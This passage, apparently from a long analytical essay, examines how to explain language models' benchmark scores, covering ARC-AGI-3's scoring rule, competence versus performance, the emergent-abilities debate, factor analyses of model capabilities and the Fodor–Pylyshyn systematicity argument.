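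The scoring rule compares the number of actions the model took on a level, a, with the human baseline, h. Leaving aside a small bonus for beating the baseline, the credit is

S = (h / a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this penalises exploration. A model that completes every level but always takes twice the baseline number of actions scores 25% under this rule, 50% if the ratio is not squared, and 100% if only completion counts. To explain the missing 75%, we would have to explain why the model wasted moves, since it evidently worked out how to win every game. The rule also gives later levels more weight, so in a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the score and the first a fifteenth.

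The computing budget was one condition that had a large effect on scores. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at maximum. The maximum-effort run also cost less than the medium one ($26,098 against $48,090) because the model needed fewer actions. Another condition is the limit on actions. *ARC-AGI-3* stops a model once it has taken five times the human number of actions on a level, and calls the effect on scores negligible because a solution that slow would earn very little. But a model stopped on one level presumably also loses the chance to do better on the next.

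The comparison is the easiest entry to get wrong. Constantin notes that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. In the Standard harness, the models differ by 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the reported difference came with a change of harness and reasoning effort. Sol also does better when it keeps its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that it then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

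The human baseline also needs careful interpretation, because it is a higher standard than the performance of the average person who tries a game. Ten people try each game. ARC Prize ranks those who complete a level by the number of actions they took and uses the upper median as the baseline, for example the third best of five. A score of 100% therefore means matching a fairly efficient player among those who succeeded.

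### Explaining a score and explaining a gain

An ability may help explain why GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% without explaining why it scores 54.9 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, or the reverse. A model that could not read the grid or reply with a legal action would score zero, so these abilities are part of the explanation of Astra's score. But if Sol has them to the same degree, they don't explain any of the difference between the two models' scores.

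Strong models seem to have been able to read the grid and use the reply format for some time. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with a handcrafted one. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a lack of these abilities was not what held such models back.

Conversely, a factor can explain all of a gain but very little of the total score. If a model stops dropping minus signs and its score on an algebra test rises from 90% to 92% as a result, better handling of minus signs explains the entire gain but little of the 92%.

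Compositional generalisation could be an ability that every successful model needs but that differs little between them, or it could be what separates a good model from a better one. Dhar and Søgaard's conclusion is about the gains from scaling and instruction tuning. They measured compositional behaviour in twelve models but took the gains in general performance from earlier papers on other models. Their comparison therefore leaves most details of those gains unspecified, including the tasks and the scoring rule. It also cannot show whether the models that became more compositional were the ones that improved most at other things.

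### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is knowledge of a language, from performance, which is its use. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) summarises the distinction as the difference between what a system knows and what it does. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. People also lose track of long sentences with several nested clauses because their memory is limited. By contrast, an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

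Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines should make the same distinction. A machine may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because of how it receives the question and has to give its answer. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely the system's behaviour meets that standard in an actual test. Defining competence this way avoids the objection that a language model does not know anything.

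A program can get a perfect score on a benchmark without any competence at the task. ARC Prize has released one that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying the moves of human players, and it could not play a new game. Cases involving language models are rarely this clear, but the paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports a suggestive one from earlier versions of the benchmark, in which numbers stand for colours. Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned the colour code or named the benchmark. The model had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC material. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a developer can train a model on so many similar puzzles that it hardly needs to adapt to new ones, and that its score then overstates its ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Gemini's knowledge of the colour code does not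 show how much of its score came from such training.

Language models' poor results on one test of grammar understated their competence. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man by the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", several words earlier. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult nested sentences of this general kind better than language models did. But as Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test items. When Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models the task, but the people had been taught it too, so the original comparison didn't show that the models were less able.

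If researchers can blame any failure on something other than the competence being tested, no result can count against the claim that a model has it. A dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy shows the difficulty. Webb and colleagues found that the models could complete patterns of letters about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell found that scores fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without tools.

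Whether that reply succeeds depends on whether counting is part of the competence in question. The same problem arises for compositional ability. A model may be able to perform each step of a long problem and combine the steps correctly, but lose an intermediate result along the way. One researcher could call this a failure of composition and another a failure of memory, and both could be right under their own definitions, so researchers have to define compositional ability before they test for it.

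Researchers can then remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the failure remains. Firestone gives two examples from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so clumsiness was at least part of the reason. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps because of their vocal tracts. When researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, he learned some words but never the grammar. His failure made it more likely that the competence was missing.

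For language models, the equivalent is to allow more written reasoning, provide a few examples or change the form of the answer. Millière and Buckner recommend the opposite check for successes, using new items and controlled conditions to rule out familiar wording and other superficial cues. They also recommend studying the internal mechanisms that produce the answers.

### When every step has to be right

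Many benchmarks give credit for an answer only if all of it is right. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model has the same chance p of getting each one right, and its errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is p²⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

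When accuracy on each step rises from 95% to 99%, the final score rises by 46 points. In this example the model has only become more accurate at the individual steps, but someone who saw only the final scores might conclude that it had suddenly learned to put them together.

This calculation is central to a dispute about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these sudden gains came from the scoring rule. In their account, the steps are the tokens of the answer. They assumed for illustration that a model's error on each token, as measured by its loss on test data, falls smoothly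 as the number of parameters N grows. The chance of a correct token is then

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The chance of getting all k tokens of an answer right is approximately p(N)ᵏ. When k is large, this stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply, although p(N) has been rising steadily throughout.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When the models added two four-digit numbers, accuracy seemed to jump in the larger ones. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They also generated more test questions, because an accuracy of one in a thousand is indistinguishable from zero on a short test. On the longer test, even the smallest models did better than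 chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave a multiple-choice answer either full credit or none.

Researchers could make an ability seem to appear suddenly by changing how they scored a network. Image-recognition networks improved gradually as they grew, but their improvement looked sudden when a network got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

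Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent and that the error rate is not constant along an answer. They also do not claim that language models never have emergent abilities. Some replies have tried to show that models do have them, using scores that can register gradual improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at successive points in training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured performance by the probability the model gave to the correct answer and by the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities given to all the options. On both measures, performance still began to improve markedly only after the training loss fell below a certain point.

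Training experiments provide further evidence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. The models' knowledge of the biographies rose sharply at a certain model size and when biographies made up a certain proportion of the training data, and the change was visible in the loss itself. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise found that several continuous measures of a model's output changed abruptly at the same time.

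Another reply, made in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), is that a measure's relation to mastery of the task matters more than its mathematical form. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and it is no use to someone who needs the total. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure may depend on what people want from the model.

The replies give good reason to reject the claim that every sudden gain is an artefact, but they do not show that the gains that vanished under a different scoring rule were real. In either case, the shape of the curve is weak evidence about composition, because a model may gradually learn to combine steps or suddenly learn a single fact. Krakauer and colleagues, discussed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that no accuracy curve can establish emergence without an account of the mechanism inside the network.

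### What the parts predict about the whole

A more direct test compares a model's score on a combined task with its scores on the parts. Suppose a model names the director of a film correctly 90% of the time and gives a director's year of birth correctly 80% of the time. A question about the birth year of a film's director needs both steps. The chance of getting both right is the chance of getting the first right, multiplied by the chance of getting the second right when the first is right. If errors on the two steps are independent, this is

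0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

This is the baseline for a model that combines the steps perfectly, and only a lower score suggests trouble in combining them.

The independence baseline, however, assumes that director errors and year errors are unrelated. In 100 questions, the model gets the director wrong in 10 and the year wrong in 20. If these errors never fall on the same question, 30 combined answers are wrong and the score is 70%. If all 10 director errors fall on questions where the year is also wrong, only 20 combined answers are wrong and the score is 80%. A model that combines the two facts perfectly could therefore score anywhere from 70% to 80%, so a score of 71% is below the 72% baseline but need not indicate a problem with combination.

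The range of possible scores grows quickly with the number of steps. With 20 steps at 95% accuracy each, a model would score 0% if the errors were spread so that every question contained exactly one, and 95% if they all fell on the same 5% of questions.

Errors on the two steps often fall on the same questions, because some questions are harder at both steps. Suppose half the films are famous, and the model gets both steps right every time for those. For the obscure half, it gets the director right 80% of the time and the year 60% of the time. The averages are still 90% and 80%, but the expected combined score is 74%, since (1 + 0.8 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.74. A model that scored 72% on these questions would match the simple baseline but fall slightly short of the 74% expected.

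A model's accuracy on a step may also differ between tests. If the researchers measured the 80% on politicians, it may not hold for film directors. If the combined question has a yes-or-no answer and the model guesses whenever it gets a step wrong, it will guess right on about half of the remaining 28% of questions, which raises the baseline from 72% to 86%. The model may also know the combined answer without using the steps.

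Finally, a small test leaves a wide margin of error. With 100 questions, a model whose true rate is 72% could easily score from 63% to 81%. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about three points either way.

Researchers can avoid much of this by testing the parts and the whole on the same cases. For each film, they ask for the director, then for that person's birth year, and separately ask the combined question. They then look only at the films for which the model got both parts right. Wrong combined answers for these films are better evidence that the model has trouble combining the steps, because it answered each step correctly for the same film.

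### The circularity problem

A score on a test of compositional generalisation is a performance, so it needs the same five entries as any other. Explaining that score by compositional generalisation can be circular. For example, researchers might see a model complete the later levels of ARC-AGI-3 and conclude that it is good at combining mechanics. If they then explain its success on those levels by its skill at combining mechanics, they have only described the success again, and they could have explained any other score in the same way.

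To avoid this, researchers have to estimate the ability on one set of items and explain performance on another. But the two sets may share more than a need for composition. If both are multiple-choice tests in English, a model that gets better at multiple choice will improve on both. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains, scores on any test of an ability also reflect features of its particular items and some random error. Several tests that differ in format and content are therefore better than one, because what they share is more likely to be the ability. Statistical studies of many benchmarks apply this idea on a larger scale.

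Researchers also have to ask what the test items cover. *Measuring what Matters* distinguishes face validity, which means that a test looks like a reasonable test of an ability, from content validity, which requires the tasks to represent all the important aspects of that ability. Dhar and Søgaard's tests have some face validity, since understanding "small elephant" involves combining meanings. Their content validity as tests of compositional ability in general is much weaker, because they all concern nouns and their modifiers. Dhar and Søgaard say that this may give a limited view. Their design avoids circularity, because the gains they wanted to explain came from different tests.

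A study of ARC-AGI-3 could avoid circularity by measuring compositional ability on puzzles unlike the benchmark's games. It might teach models pairs of simple mechanics, one mechanic at a time, and measure how much worse they do when a puzzle combines the two. It would then check whether, among models that do equally well on the early levels of the games, those with the smallest drop do best on the later ones. Later levels may also be longer, so the study would need a separate measure of how well each model copes with length. If models with smaller drops still did better after accounting for length, compositional ability would be a serious candidate for explaining the performance, though showing that a gain came about through it (mediation) would take further evidence.

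## Whether performance is one quantity or several

People who ask why large language models perform so well usually mean their performance on many tasks, not on one benchmark. One ability might explain all of this performance if it is a single quantity, but Dhar and Søgaard argue that it has many facets. Increasing model size and instruction tuning both generally raise performance, but in their experiments larger models were usually more compositional, while instruction-tuned models often were not.

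There is also a good case that performance is one quantity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model gets a higher number for doing better on harder benchmarks. The index predicts a model's scores on individual benchmarks very well, which it would do poorly if the benchmarks measured unrelated things. Epoch AI also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

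A model that does well in one field will probably do well in others, which would be surprising if each field required a separate ability. If a single ability explains all the scores, compositional ability is one candidate.

### How to look for a common quantity

Psychologists have long studied whether people's scores on different tests reflect one ability or several, and researchers now apply the same statistical methods to language models. These methods could be used, for example, to compare four models' scores on an algebra test and a history test.

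| Model | Algebra | History | Average | Algebra minus history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 90 | 80 | −20 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 30 | 50 | 40 | −20 |

Models that are better at algebra tend to be better at history, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two tests. The first component in a principal component analysis is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation among the models as possible. In this table it weights the tests equally, so it amounts to their average.

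Both tests have a mean of 60, and the squared distances of the eight scores from 60 add up to 4,000. If we replace every score with its model's average, the sum falls to 3,200. The first component therefore explains 80% of the variance. The second component, the difference between a model's two scores, explains the other 20%.

A component that explains 80% of the variance in scores can still leave out large differences between models on particular subjects. For example, two models can have the same average score even though one is 20 points better at algebra and the other is 20 points better at history.

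Factor analysis is a related method that starts from an assumption about where scores come from. In its simplest form,

x = λF + e,

where x is a model's score on a benchmark, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. F is the model's level on a factor that nobody can observe directly, also rescaled, and e is whatever affects that benchmark alone, including random error. The loading, λ, is how strongly the benchmark reflects the factor. Its square is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the factor explains 81% of the variance in one and 64% in the other, and the correlation between them should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers work backwards from the correlations to the loadings, and add more factors if one cannot reproduce the correlations.

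Neither method determines what a factor represents, so researchers judge what the tasks with the highest loadings have in common. Burnell, Hao and colleagues acknowledge in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) that this is somewhat subjective.

### One factor or three

Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models, released between 2020 and early 2023, on 27 tasks from a public collection called HELM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token of ordinary text) and reasoning. These factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively.

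Their best evidence against a single quantity comes from instruction tuning. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), with no clear difference in comprehension. This fits Dhar and Søgaard's view well because it suggests the same change to a model can improve one kind of performance and harm another.

But Burnell and colleagues compared existing models, which differed in many ways besides instruction tuning. Two large versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored above 3 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored much above 1, so these two probably influenced the result heavily. The three factors fitted the data rather poorly by the usual standards, as one would expect with only 29 models. However, a second method, better suited to small samples, produced nearly the same groups of tasks.

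A much larger analysis, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), found that one general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 were left. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking a range of cognitive tests.

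Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities underneath the general one, but their data did not support this. A single factor did not fit well either, so they had to add a weaker one for knowledge and reading. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that the number of parameters explained only about 25% of the variation in the general factor, so the factor was more than a measure of size.

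In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), the first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation. Within most model families, it rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The main analysis included only base models, to avoid the complications of instruction tuning, so it left out a change that had affected Burnell and colleagues' factors in opposite ways.

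Later studies cover stronger models and harder tests. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark that contributed much to it had a positive weight. The second component was only borderline significant. It was high for models that did well at operating computers and doing office work but poorly at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

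The evidence for a single factor looked strong again in 2026, when *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance, with every loading above 0.76. The paper treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a weakness of current evaluation, since many benchmarks apparently measure the same thing. It therefore proposes new tests of more basic cognitive tasks.

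### Why the studies disagree

The number of factors found depends partly on the tests used. Four of Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks measured language modelling directly, and they formed a factor of their own. Ilić and Gignac had no such tasks, so they could not have found that factor. Nine of their 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and they concede that using such similar tests may have inflated the general factor. They also had no tests of spatial ability, which are standard in studies of human intelligence. *ADELE technical blog*, a discussion of how to evaluate AI, argues more broadly that psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and that nobody has yet done the same for language models.

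The choice of models matters just as much. The general factor in the table above came entirely from comparing strong models with weak ones. If we drop the weak models C and D, the remaining two both average 80, so the average no longer distinguishes them. The correlation between algebra and history changes from 0.6 to −1, and the difference between the two scores explains all of the variance.

Real data has the same problem, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering long periods will show higher correlations for this reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) includes time in its analysis of 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. For understanding what makes one current model better than another, correlations among models of similar age and strength are more informative than correlations across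 the field's whole history.

Missing scores also complicate the question, since few models have been tested on every benchmark. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models. This is reasonable, but it may make the scores look more alike than they are.

### What a common factor could be

Even a factor that appeared with every choice of models and tests could have several causes. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes separate work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. If a company had one team working on mathematics and another on coding, its models' scores in both would rise together each year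 even if neither team's work helped the other.

Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries stronger evidence, although developers might spend this way even if training on one task helped with many others.

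A third possibility is that the tests draw on overlapping sets of abilities. Suppose a quiz requires reading and factual knowledge, a set of word problems requires reading and arithmetic, and a task about population figures requires arithmetic and factual knowledge. If the three abilities are independent, vary equally and count equally, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5 because the two tests share one ability. The first principal component then explains two-thirds of the variance, about as much as Ilić and Gignac's general factor, even though no ability contributes to all three tests. Burnell and colleagues similarly suggest that people's abilities may be correlated because complex tasks tend to require several of them at once.

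A strong general factor is therefore only weak evidence for or against compositional generalisation as the explanation of performance. The factor might be compositional ability, but it might also be how much a model has learned from its training data, the quality of that data, or the combined effect of many separate improvements. Burnell and colleagues labelled each task with the main ability it tests, such as comprehension or mathematical reasoning, and none of the labels was composition, so their factors could include compositional ability without anyone being able to identify it.

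Factor analysis also relies on differences among models, so it would miss compositional ability if every model needed it and had it to the same degree.

In my judgement the single score is a good summary of how far models have advanced, but a poor basis for explaining why.

 

Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field.

### One average, very different tasks

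Success rates can vary widely even when the same company's agents do the same general kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks from OpenAI's staff. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help. Between August and mid-October, their estimated success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs for problems but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

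An explanation of the 46% would have to cover both kinds of work. Composition might explain the difference between them, since code for serving models has many parts that must work together, while monitoring may mostly repeat one skill. The figures are not enough to confirm this, because the two jobs probably also differ in what the agents need to know and how easily a small mistake ruins the result. To find out, OpenAI would need to measure how well the agents do on each part of the coding work separately.

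The average is also hard to compare over time. It was only 23% in March, but the mix of tasks had changed by October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The agents may have improved, or researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. The average would still rise from 52% to 65.5% if monitoring tasks went from half of the total to three-quarters.

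### Two models with an average of 70

An average score can hide the difference that matters for compositional generalisation. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions test single steps and half combine two of those steps. The last column of the table gives the expected score on the combinations if a model combined the steps perfectly and its errors on the individual steps were independent.

| Model | Parts | Combinations | Average | Expected on combinations |
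|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 50 | 70 | 81 |
| Y | 70 | 70 | 70 | 49 |

Model X does well on the individual steps but scores 31 points lower than expected on combinations, which suggests it has trouble combining the steps. Model Y scores 21 points higher than expected on combinations. Either its errors on the two steps always occur on the same questions, or it gets some combined answers right without getting both steps right, perhaps because it has memorised those answers.

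The averages alone show no difference between X and Y. They also don't show which score has improved. Suppose a new version of X averages 75. If its score on combinations rose from 50 to 60, better composition is a plausible explanation. But if its score on parts rose from 90 to 100 instead, the model has become better at single steps and no better at combining them.

Even the ranking of the two models depends on the mix of questions. If 80% of the questions tested parts, X would beat Y by 82 to 70. If 80% tested combinations, Y would win by 70 to 58. Both results would be correct, but a researcher would need the separate scores to tell whether compositional ability explained the winner's success.

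### The facets to keep apart

The factor studies group tasks by how models' scores vary, not by whether a task requires composition, so they do not provide a ready-made list of facets. Answering this question requires separate scores for at least six facets.

| Facet | Example | Is composing a plausible cause of success? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | Giving Martin Scorsese's year of birth | Hardly, beyond understanding the question |
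| Single skills | Sorting a short list | Only if the skill itself consists of smaller ones |
| Combinations of skills | Extracting prices from a letter, converting them and sorting them | Yes, unless the model has learned the whole task directly |
| Length of task | Making 50 changes to a program instead of five | Partly, since a long task may also strain memory or allow more errors |
| Reliability | Solving the same problem on ten attempts out of ten | Possibly, but many other causes are likely |
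| Following instructions | Answering in French, in two sentences, without naming anyone | Yes for new combinations of instructions, less so for one familiar instruction |

Task length and reliability are especially easy to confuse with composition. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, combines the two in its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long it typically takes people, that a model completes half the time. The measure is useful for tracking progress, but a longer horizon could mean that a model makes fewer mistakes on each step, keeps track of more information or combines skills better.

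OpenAI's agents likewise did worse on longer tasks, completing 35% of those that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers could separate length from composition by lengthening a task in two ways, adding either steps that use the same skill or an equal number of steps that use different skills. If the model's score fell much further with different skills, even though it was equally good at each skill separately, the extra loss would be a sign that it has difficulty combining them.

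Measuring reliability requires repeated attempts at the same tasks. One model might solve the same 50 tasks out of 100 every time, while another solves each of the 100 tasks on half of its attempts. Both score 50%. The first model may lack a skill or be unable to combine the ones it has. The second has produced correct solutions to all 100 tasks, so an explanation of its failures has to account for its inconsistency.

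## What it takes for an ability to explain a performance

Separate scores for parts and combinations can show that a model combines skills well, but not that this ability explains its success elsewhere. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what a compositional explanation must achieve, though their subject was human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks could not explain a basic fact about human thought.

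### The 1988 argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared neural networks with classical systems, which store symbols and apply rules to them according to how the symbols are arranged, as an ordinary computer program does. Their argument has five steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
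3. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. A neural network either lacks representations with this structure or has them because it implements a classical system.
5. A network without the structure cannot explain systematicity. If a network implements a classical system, the classical system provides the explanation.

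They concluded that neural networks are not a rival theory of the mind, although they may describe how the brain carries out classical processes.

Fodor and Pylyshyn began their argument that thought is systematic by looking at language. A tourist with a phrase book might know one sentence and not its reverse, but native speakers have no such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals have few such gaps, and that an animal able to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

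If sentences are built from shared parts, that would explain why people who understand one sentence also understand others like it. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and English allows a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase in that order, a speaker who knows this can form both the sentence that starts with "John" and the one that starts with "the girl". If each sentence were a single unit, understanding one would help with the other no more than understanding "rabbit" helps with "tree". Similarly, people who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it when a third name is added, because both inferences apply the same rule to sentences of the same form.

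Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of a neural network has one node for each thought. The node labels help the reader but have no effect on the network, so a designer could include a node for "John loves the girl" and leave out the one for "the girl loves John". The designer could also choose to always include both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that one then has to explain "how nature contrives to produce only systematic minds".

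A computer illustrates their point about implementation. A program may carry out one instruction at a time while electrical activity takes place throughout the machine. Both descriptions are true, but only the description of the program explains why the machine gives the right answer to a sum. If a neural network implemented a classical system, the network would correspond to the machine and the classical system to the program. *Systematicity redux* therefore presents the challenge as a dilemma, in which a network theory of the mind is either inadequate or not an alternative to the classical theory.

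### Three replies

Tim van Gelder's reply concerns the third step. A written sentence literally contains its parts, so the words "the girl" appear on the page whenever someone writes "John loves the girl". Van Gelder called this concatenative compositionality and argued that a representation can be compositional without it, as long as a system can reliably build the whole from its parts and recover the parts when it needs them.

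Paul Smolensky designed networks that do this, which challenges the claim that a network must either lack compositional structure or implement a classical system. His method, the tensor product, assigns a list of numbers to each thing and each role. In a very small version, John is (1, 2), the girl is (2, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1), and the role of loved one is (1, −1). To make John the lover, the network multiplies each of his numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Making the girl the loved one gives a grid with rows (2, −2) and (1, −1). The network adds the two grids to represent "John loves the girl".

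| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 3, −1 | 3, 1 |
| The girl loves John | 3, 1 | 3, −1 |

Without the roles, adding John's numbers to the girl's would give the same result, (3, 3), for both sentences. The roles let the network work out who loves whom. For each row of the grid, it multiplies the numbers by the role's numbers, adds the products and halves the sum. For "John loves the girl" and the role of the one who loves, this gives (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 and (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, which is John's list, although that list doesn't appear in the grid itself.

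Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that mental processes cannot respond to parts that are present only in this hidden way. An experiment in *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) suggests they can. Chalmers trained one network to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into 13 numbers each. He then trained a second network to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive equivalent, without unpacking it into words. After training on 75 sentences, the second network converted all 50 remaining sentences correctly, and it did equally well in the other direction.

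The experiment was small. Each position in a sentence had only five options, every sentence had the same form, and the first network had already learned to encode all of the sentences. Chalmers himself points out that people don't need to hear more than half of the possible sentences before they can do this. But one working example is enough to refute Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that such processing was impossible.

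Chalmers also attacked the logic of the 1988 argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network with one node per concept cannot be compositional, and that spreading each concept over many nodes makes no difference. Together these claims imply that no network can be compositional. Yet everyone in the dispute, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, accepts that a network can implement a classical system and would then be compositional. Chalmers compares them to a scientist who proves that life cannot arise on any planet and, when reminded of the Earth, replies that she meant any other planet. If her proof made no exception for the Earth, it must contain a mistake, and the corrected proof may allow life on other planets too.

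Chalmers thinks the mistake was to assume that a concept always activates the same nodes in the same way. In Smolensky's networks, the pattern for John depends on his role in the sentence. A defender of the argument could instead read it as a claim about all systems without classical parts, which would exempt networks that implement such parts. Chalmers replies that the argument would then assume what it was meant to prove. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that the argument fails, but maintains that the supposed counterexamples do not refute its conclusion.

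### Why a system is compositional

Fodor and McLaughlin also raised an objection that matters more for explaining performance. They said the challenge was to explain why minds must be systematic if the network theory is true, and that showing a network could be systematic did not meet it. Smolensky could wire a network to represent both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", but the same design would also let him wire one that represented only the first.

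Chalmers answered that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody thinks this makes human systematicity an accident. The relevant question is whether a system would still become compositional if it developed under somewhat different conditions. He therefore asked for a property that makes any network that has it compositional, and an explanation of why networks acquire that property as they develop. In 1993 researchers had examples of the property but no explanation of how networks come to acquire it.

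Classical systems do not guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could give a system symbols for John, the girl and loving, and then add a rule that "the girl" may never come first. The system would have structured representations but still be unable to represent "the girl loves John". As Russin and colleagues recount, Robert Hadley concluded that it was too strong to demand that a theory make systematicity necessary. With suitable extra assumptions, classical and connectionist theories both imply that minds are systematic, and Hadley thought either could explain why they are.

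Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, agrees that the theories are in the same position but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that neither explains systematicity, because both depend on arbitrary assumptions, and a theory can imply a fact without explaining it. He compares them to an astronomy in which everything circles the Earth, which can account for Venus always appearing near the Sun by adding a rule that the two travel together. If Venus instead orbits the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, it must always appear near the Sun, and no such rule is needed. Hadley objected that many accepted scientific explanations would fail Aizawa's standard.

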